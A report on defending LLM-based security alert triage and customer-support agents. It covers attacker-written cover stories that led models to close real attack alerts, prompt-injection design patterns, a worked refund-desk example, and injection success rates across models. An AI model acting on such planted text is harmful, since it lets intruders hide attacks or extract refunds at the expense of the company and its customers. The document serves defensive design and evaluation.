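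The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the alerts given a 1% chance of being an attack are attacks. Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,000 closed alerts is an attack, a company would have to review about 6,000 closed alerts and find no attacks.

Chen and colleagues reject any triage guide that misses an attack in testing, so they don't have to decide how bad a missed attack would be. A system can still be useful under this rule. For one type of alert, their method raised accuracy from 21.7% to 90.7% without missing an attack, measured on the same alerts it learned from. But passing a test on a small sample can't establish a miss rate as low as 0.05%.

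### How reinforcement learning changed wrongful closures

Before the reinforcement learning, Canale gave Qwen3-4B supervised training on alerts paired with correct answers. To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of the training data. Four of those ten types produced the 83 unfamiliar attack alerts in the test.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
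|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 13.5–33.5% | 43.4–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |

All six reinforcement learning runs made the model close more attack alerts, both familiar and unfamiliar. A second pass of supervised training made it close fewer, and it still closed almost as many false positives as it did after the first pass.

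In a separate test, Canale trained a model on all 26 types. Reinforcement learning reduced its wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%, though this was a single run. One possible explanation is that the reward moves models towards a similar closure rate, whether they start above or below it. Canale considers it plausible that the 0.4 threshold caused the harmful closures, but could not confirm this without seeing the probability the model gave each alert.

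A higher penalty for wrongful closures did not reliably reduce them. Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. The share of unfamiliar attack alerts closed fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in one run but rose from 67.5% to 69.9% in another.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), partly explains this. The model answered each alert eight times. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it, the closing answer gets an adjusted score of about −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because the larger penalty increases both that answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. The size of the penalty can make a difference only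 if the eight answers include at least three different scores.

Other research has found a different problem with dividing by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. With standard GRPO, the model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Without the division, the gap fell to about 4 points and accuracy stayed about the same.

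Canale's results come from one small model and one simulator. In each run, at most 39 of the 320 training alerts produced any learning signal, because the eight answers to each of the other alerts all received the same score. The six runs justify testing a model on unfamiliar attacks after reinforcement learning, but they don't show that such training always makes triage worse.

### Why stated confidence gave little protection

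Every model that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert. The supervised examples all contained that number, so the models learned to repeat it. A rule that closes alerts only when confidence is at least 0.9 therefore could not stop any of their mistakes.

The Gemini models did vary their confidence, but it was not very informative. Canale measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what actually happened, so lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that states 50% every time, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Two of the cover stories that Gemini 4 accepted got past the confidence rule, so it must have stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in both.

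Reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew. Scoring the answer and the stated confidence separately reduced the overconfidence and kept the gain in accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried this on security alerts.

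Canale recommends leaving statements of confidence out of the training examples and having software calculate confidence separately from the model's text. The software could take the probability the model gives to the word "benign" and adjust it using past alerts with known outcomes. Canale did not test this.

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale's recommended system relies less on the model's judgement:

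1. Rare and severe signals, such as an attempt to load code into a machine's operating system, go straight to analysts.
2. Fusion combines the other signals and passes part of each one's weight to linked people, devices and services.
3. A policy in ordinary code sends every alert with a risk of at least 0.9 to analysts without asking the model.
4. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts and may close one only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

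In three simulations with 209 attacks, the first two stages detected 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 passed all 25 to analysts and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained events from an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The second step makes it more likely that another alert stays open, because it raises alerts about several linked people or machines. It also creates more work for analysts, who had to open more than four case files for each attack detected.

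Better fusion made the largest difference. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it ran after the simpler kind of fusion and 67% when it ran after the linked kind, with 3.3 false positives a day either way. The confidence rule stopped the model from closing alerts for four attacks across the three simulations. Moving the risk policy from after the model to before it cut model calls by 19%. The move changed no decisions, because the confidence rule already kept the model from closing the alerts that the policy covers.

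When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the model that had received one pass of supervised training, that model lost 15 of the 25 attacks despite the safeguards. The version with two passes lost none but left 10.2 false positives a day.

Canale also ran the adaptive attacker against this system. Only eight of the 25 attacks included text that the attacker could write. In one of them, Gemini 4 closed the only alert before the attacker had planted anything, although it had kept the same alert open earlier. The attacker failed to hide any of the other seven attacks. In two of them, it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but other alerts about the same attack stayed open. Seven failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 35%, so this is only modest evidence of resistance.

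After fixing the design, Canale generated three new simulations. The system detected 128 of 216 attacks, and Gemini 4 lost four of those, or about 3%, so the earlier score of zero was partly luck. Far more attacks, 88, never raised an alert.

### Unfamiliar attacks and real logs

Most of those undetected attacks were of unfamiliar types. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 attack types and written the other ten afterwards. In the first three simulations, the complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the unfamiliar types (17%). The fresh simulations gave similar results. An LLM at the end of the system can't correct this, because it receives only the alerts that earlier stages raise.

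Some of the gaps were easy to close once Canale knew about them. Three of the ten attack types involved copying unusually large amounts of data, and each was visible in only one log. After Canale added rules that compared each volume with the normal level for that hour, the system found 29 of 39 such attacks without producing more false positives. But Canale wrote these rules after seeing the failures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar attacks.

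Canale also ran the detectors and fusion, without the LLM, on real logs. One set contained 1.05 billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including the activity of a red team, people authorised to attack the network as a test. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the versions tested produced only one alert that caught the red team, covering 19 of its 169 recorded actions. These logs came from one source and had no records linking accounts to people and devices, so fusion had little to combine.

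One version of the system detected all three labelled attacks within minutes in records from one computer in a research exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But it also produced 109 false positives a day, and no version detected any of the attacks while producing ten or fewer a day.

The simulation provides every log and every link between them, so its detection rates are probably higher than a real company would see. The model's errors in judgement may carry over to real companies more readily, because it made them even with good evidence.

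### How agents investigate alerts

In most of Canale's tests, the software chose the evidence for the model. ALERT-BENCH, an October 2026 benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, instead gives an agent one alert, and the agent must search for the rest of the evidence. Its logs were recorded on a test network under attack. The five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and all five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

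Of the 602 attack alerts that the five designs wrongly closed between them, 211 had no search results at all. One design, which chose each search after reading the previous result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong name or hour.

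Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. In another, it corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132 errors. The simplest design, which made at most three searches and did not review its answer, had the best overall score and cost the least.

The agents also did not investigate alerts more thoroughly before closing them than before passing them to an analyst. Four of the five designs found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

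Tsegai and colleagues designed an alternative called AIDA, which splits the work between several agents. The first investigates and proposes a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for errors or gaps. The third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. It can close an alert only if it has a positive reason to believe the activity is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

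AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that were real attacks. It made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with roughly 2 cents for the simplest design.

The debate between agents probably explains less of this improvement than it seems to. In a test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. It had been instructed to treat missing an attack as much worse than escalating a harmless alert, and not to conclude from an empty search that an alert was harmless. In the main test, the final agent overruled the first agent 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. The debate therefore saved analysts' time but did not catch any attacks that the first agent had missed.

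The attack alerts also lacked variety. Automated scans of websites produced 220 of the 225, and AIDA missed four of the other five. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks, but that is a small sample.

These misses are not directly comparable with Canale's lost attacks, because Canale counted an attack as lost only when no alert about it remained. One scan can raise dozens of alerts, so an agent that misses half of them may still reveal the scan to an analyst.

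ALERT-BENCH also contains no text written to mislead the agent. AIDA may be vulnerable to such text, because it needs a positive reason to close an alert and a convincing cover story supplies one. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the agents access to records of approved maintenance and other changes. The agents could then check a cover story against those records, as long as the intruder can't edit them.

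## Limiting what a manipulated model can do at a support desk

A company can assume that attackers will sometimes manipulate its model, and build the rest of the system so that they gain little from doing so. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways of building agents on this assumption and works through ten example applications, including a customer-service chatbot. The paper includes no experiments, so it can't show how many attacks the designs would stop in practice or how much useful work they would prevent.

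Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for the person or program that reads it next. A link that sends customer data to an outsider or text that manipulates a second agent would break this rule.

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so a hostile sentence in anything it reads can affect every later step. The six patterns interrupt this loop at different points. All of them restrict what the agent can do, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with the current kind of language model.

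### Six patterns and what they give up

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the action's result. At a support desk, it might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password page. Hostile text in the order record can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. The customer's message can still lead to the wrong choice, so every action on the list has to be safe for anyone who can write to the desk to trigger. Because the list is fixed, the desk can't handle requests that its developers didn't foresee.

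In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent can read tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to a manager plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action, though it can change the email's contents. The pattern is a poor fit for customer tickets because the agent bases its plan on the ticket, which an attacker may have written.

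With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each untrusted document. Each copy has no harmful tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only those answers, combines them. If the task is to find invoices, a hostile file can cause the model to count it as an invoice but can't change how the system treats the next file. However, no model compares the full texts, and a helpdesk might want that comparison to notice that thirty differently worded tickets describe one outage.

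The dual-LLM pattern, which the paper credits to Simon Willison, uses a privileged model that plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named slot, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. For example, the privileged model can order an email to "the address found in the message", and ordinary code fills in the address when the email is sent. The privileged model can't react to what the message says, and an attacker may still control what is in the slot.

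Code-then-execute takes this further by having the model write a short program that calls the tools and the quarantined models. A program can express more complicated plans than a list can, but the model has to write it before seeing the data. As with a fixed plan, hostile data can still change the text of an email that the program sends.

Context minimisation removes text once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the message into a database search, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone. The answer then can't take account of anything the customer mentioned that wasn't in the search.

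### The paper's furniture shop

In their customer-service example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for a furniture shop's chatbot that can answer product questions, file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations.

A furniture shop can use a classifier to reject support messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier makes one decision per message, so a customer can get an unrelated request through by adding a question about a sofa. Another defense is an action selector, which compares the embedding of each message with those of approved requests and carries out a request only if the match is close enough. An attacker might cause a wrong match, but should only be able to reach actions that the shop considers safe. The selector also turns away honest customers with unusual requests.

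The third design adds context minimisation for answers that a model has to summarise or format. Without it, an attacker could trick a customer into pasting text that makes the chatbot put the customer's data into a link to the attacker's website.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider keeping the chatbot on topic the largest problem in this application. That judgment is right only if the shop reliably prevents customers from acting on each other's orders and the documents the chatbot searches come from the company itself. Meta's reset tool shows that an identity check can fail. The documents no longer all come from the company if the chatbot searches product reviews or old tickets for similar problems, because strangers wrote those.

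### One refund ticket from start to finish

The shop could apply these ideas to refunds. Suppose a customer bought a lamp for $60 and writes that it arrived broken. The limits below are only examples.

1. The customer logs in, and the software attaches the account number to the ticket.
2. A model without tools reads the message. It can return only an eight-digit order number and one of five reasons: damaged, not delivered, wrong item, changed mind or other.
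3. Ordinary code rejects any answer that doesn't fit this format, and checks that the order belongs to the customer's account.
4. The code takes the price from the order record. It checks that the price is no more than $100, that the shop hasn't already refunded the order, and that the account has had fewer than two automatic refunds in the past year.
5. If the ticket passes every check and the reason isn't "other", the code returns the money to the card that paid for the lamp. Otherwise, it sends the ticket to a person.
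6. The customer receives a standard reply, which the code fills in from the order record.

The restricted answer comes from the map-reduce pattern, and leaving the message out of the reply is a form of context minimisation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that software can enforce the answer's format while the model writes, and that commercial suppliers already offer this. The format therefore doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

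A hostile ticket could still do some damage:

| What the customer tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Give another customer's order number | The ownership check fails and a person sees the ticket |
| Demand $5,000 for the lamp | No effect, because the model's answer has no field for an amount |
| Claim a second refund for the same lamp | The check on earlier refunds fails and a person sees the ticket |
| Say that an undamaged lamp is broken | The shop loses $60 |
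| Make the model choose a false reason | The shop may pay wrongly, and its records of faulty products become less accurate |
| Add text meant for the reviewer | The text reaches the reviewer if the code refers the ticket |

A customer could tell the same lie about the lamp on a web form with a menu of reasons, so the model gives the customer no new power. A shop doesn't need a model for this step if all its customers will use such a form. The model is useful when customers describe the problem in their own words, especially by email.

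The desk also needs a daily cap on automatic refunds across all accounts, which would stop fraud that uses many accounts from growing unnoticed. One account can get at most $200 a year without a person's approval, but a thief with 1,000 accounts could get $200,000. Each account would need real orders, which makes the fraud slower and more expensive.

The sender's message in a referred ticket can mislead the reviewer, so the review page should show the order record and the failed check before the message. A second model's summary of the ticket can also be misleading, as GPT-4o-mini's summaries of hostile log entries were.

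This design works less well for security alerts because the label alone can close a real alert, so Canale put a policy in ordinary code before the model.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. The model that reads the refund ticket needs access only to that ticket. The refund program needs permission to refund existing orders up to $100, but not to read card numbers or change delivery addresses. The program that sends replies doesn't need permission to issue refunds. If these programs have separate credentials, a fault in one doesn't give an attacker the powers of the others.

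Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible, as with ServiceNow's role masking. Tools also need scrutiny, because some can do more than their names imply. The standard "find" command, for example, can run code on the files it locates, so the researchers suggest giving the agent a replacement that can only search.

The tools have to enforce these limits, because a manipulated model can ignore a prompt instruction such as "never refund more than $100". *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a post for the internet company Akamai, illustrates this with a fictional AI travel agent that looks for proof of payment in the conversation, where an attacker can forge it. The booking software should check the company's own database instead, which is also the remedy for the forged refund approval that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire described.

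The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, gives similar advice in its list of the ten main risks of LLM applications. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and "excessive agency", or giving a model too much power, third. In that edition, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will get past the model's instructions, and to cut back the model's tools and permissions.

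### How often attacks fool current models

The alternative is to rely on the model to recognise an attack. Models have become much better at this. Developers publish some of the evidence in system cards, the safety test reports they release with new models.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injections therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier model. A company that uses a model to summarise customers' tickets for its staff should therefore pay more attention to the figure for indirect injections.

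The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark for indirect injection, which The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and screen-operating agents. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, and 2.0% when the attacker had 15. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

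PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, found higher rates in *FrontierBreach*. It took professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. The published settings give *k* = 5, which probably means five attempts at each case.

| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | no figure | 2.4% |
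| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no figure | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | no figure | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | no figure | 91.4% |

Opus 5 did five times worse on the second test, apparently with fewer attempts per case, so neither number should be treated as the model's general failure rate. The companies also have opposite interests, since a developer benefits from a low rate and PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates. The benchmark's margins of error are wide, at ±2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±4.2 for Fable 5.2. The large differences between models are more reliable, so a support desk that replaced Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro to save money would probably become much easier to attack.

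Extra safeguards around a model can help considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added a scan of incoming text and a second check that blocks dangerous actions. That result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of 2% or 3%, and a company that uses the same model without these safeguards shouldn't expect to match it.

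### Why a low rate may not be low enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so small chances add up, as with Meta's assistant. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance would be 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. A desk that receives 2,000 tickets a day might not notice 1,000 hostile ones spread over a month, because they would make up less than 2% of its tickets.

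Real attempts aren't independent, as older results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some situations were much harder to attack than others, so further attempts at the hard ones achieved little.

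An average can also hide differences between products built on the same model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A company therefore needs to test its own support system with its own tools, and allow the testers many attempts.

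Attackers can also learn from each refusal, which may make later attempts more likely to succeed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations against GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Two of Amazon's models, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Micro, were among the few that resisted attacks better in conversations. The attacks included attempts to obtain hate speech and other forbidden content, so the rates don't directly apply to attempts to obtain refunds.

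Training agents on more prompt injections can leave them easier to hijack, according to research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). Many of the attacks that testers collect are repeats, so a large collection may cover only a few methods. Filters have a similar weakness because they also have to recognise the attack. Many published defences that looked strong in their original tests have failed when researchers let attackers adapt to them.

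OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own products. According to Penligent, OpenAI advised in March 2026 that systems should be designed to limit the effects of a successful manipulation, rather than rely on identifying every malicious input. OpenAI also observed that effective attacks increasingly resemble the persuasion fraudsters use on people.

A resistant model and a good filter are still useful at the refund desk because they would reduce false labels and the number of hostile tickets that reach staff. But checking that an order belongs to the customer works equally well whether attacks fool the model 0.2% or 50% of the time.

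### The workload of human approval

If the refund desk receives 2,000 tickets a day and refers 5% of them to a person, reviewing those 100 tickets at three minutes each takes five hours. Referring 15% would take 15 hours, or nearly two full-time employees. Cutting each review to one minute would bring the total back to five hours, but a reviewer might then have time to read only the summary.

An attacker can deliberately add to the review work by sending tickets that fail a check. Reviewing 500 of these tickets takes 25 hours, and honest customers in the queue have to wait. The shop can limit this by allowing each account only one open exception at a time.

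There is little direct evidence on how well people review an AI system's proposed actions at a support desk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but the research they cite comes from other settings, including a literature review on mental fatigue, a study of privacy notifications in apps, and experiments on whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a person. They conclude from this research that people stop reading requests that annoy them, experts often ignore useful suggestions, and laypeople often rely too much on algorithms. These findings make careless approval plausible but do not show how common it is.

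Reviewers also need requests they can understand and check. In the paper's example of an assistant that manages files, users would have to approve commands that many of them couldn't understand, and an attacker could make a harmful command look ordinary. In its email example, even a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters. Supervised execution, in which a tool waits for approval, therefore works best when the reviewer can compare a short proposal with facts from a trusted database. A reviewer can judge "Refund $60 for order 48213377, delivered Tuesday, no earlier refunds" much more easily than a page of the model's reasoning.

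A company can measure how well its staff review tickets by adding test tickets that they should reject. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true detection rate is probably between about 70% and 97%. This estimate is rough, but the company could still use it to identify a team that approves nearly everything. The test tickets should look real and must not be able to trigger a real payment.

### What to log

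A log should allow an investigator to reconstruct what happened to any ticket without asking the model. At the refund desk, this means recording:

- the original message and attachments, and the account that sent them
- the full input to the model, with the versions of the model and the prompt
- the model's answer, including any answer that the code rejected
- the result of each check and the database values behind it
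- the action, its amount, and the credential that carried it out
- who reviewed the ticket, what they saw, what they decided and how long they took

The software around the model, not the model, should write the log entries, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

Poor records make it hard to tell how much damage an attacker did. Meta could give only an upper bound on the number of stolen Instagram accounts, and no public log shows whether Cline's triage agent followed the planted instructions. A company that records the model's full input can also search old tickets for a newly discovered attack.

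These logs will contain personal data and hostile text. The company should limit access to people who need it and delete entries when they're no longer useful. If another model later analyses the logs, it needs the same restrictions as the one that read the original tickets.

### Auditing closed tickets

Staff already review referred tickets. The other 1,900 each day need an audit, because a thief who receives a refund won't report the mistake. If staff check 20 of these at random each day, at three minutes each, the audit takes an hour a day and covers 300 tickets in 15 days. If they find no errors in those 300, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to about 19 wrong decisions a day.

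Random checks are also bad at finding rare attacks. If two of the day's 1,900 tickets are fraudulent, a random sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including either. Even after 15 such days, the chance of catching at least one is about 27%. The shop therefore needs a second sample of tickets that are more likely to be a problem, such as refunds just below the $100 limit, tickets from new accounts, and tickets the system closed without doing anything. It should keep this sample separate from the random one, because the error rate among suspicious tickets can't be used as the rate for all tickets.

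Ordinary code should choose both samples, so that nothing written in a ticket can keep it out of the audit. Auditors should read the original message and decide what they would have done before they see the model's label, because otherwise they may just agree with it. Reopened tickets and complaints are also evidence of valid requests that the system refused.

### Switching the automation off

The off switch belongs in the software that carries out actions, because a model that has failed may not follow an instruction to stop. At the refund desk, one switch could stop automatic payments while the model continues to sort tickets, and another could send every new ticket straight to staff. Whoever is on duty should be able to use either switch without waiting for a software release.

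Code can stop payments by itself when the warning signs are clear enough, such as a daily refund total at twice its usual level, a sudden rise in failed ownership checks, or the loss of the log. A false alarm would delay some refunds until a person investigated, which usually does less harm than letting a fraud continue overnight. An attacker could trigger such a stop on purpose, so the company should also treat repeated stops as a possible attack.

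After stopping the agent from taking on new work, the company also has to cancel queued payments, revoke the credentials the agent could use, and test that the old ones no longer work. Otherwise, an attacker who already has a working credential, such as the publishing token that Cline left active, can still use it.

Switching off the automation also requires people to take over its work. If each of the 2,000 daily tickets takes three minutes, the work adds up to 100 hours a day, or between 12 and 13 full-time staff. A company that has kept only one reviewer can't handle that volume. It would have to decide in advance which tickets come first, which can wait, and what to tell customers about the delay. It should also practise by turning the automation off for an hour on a quiet day and seeing how quickly the queue grows.
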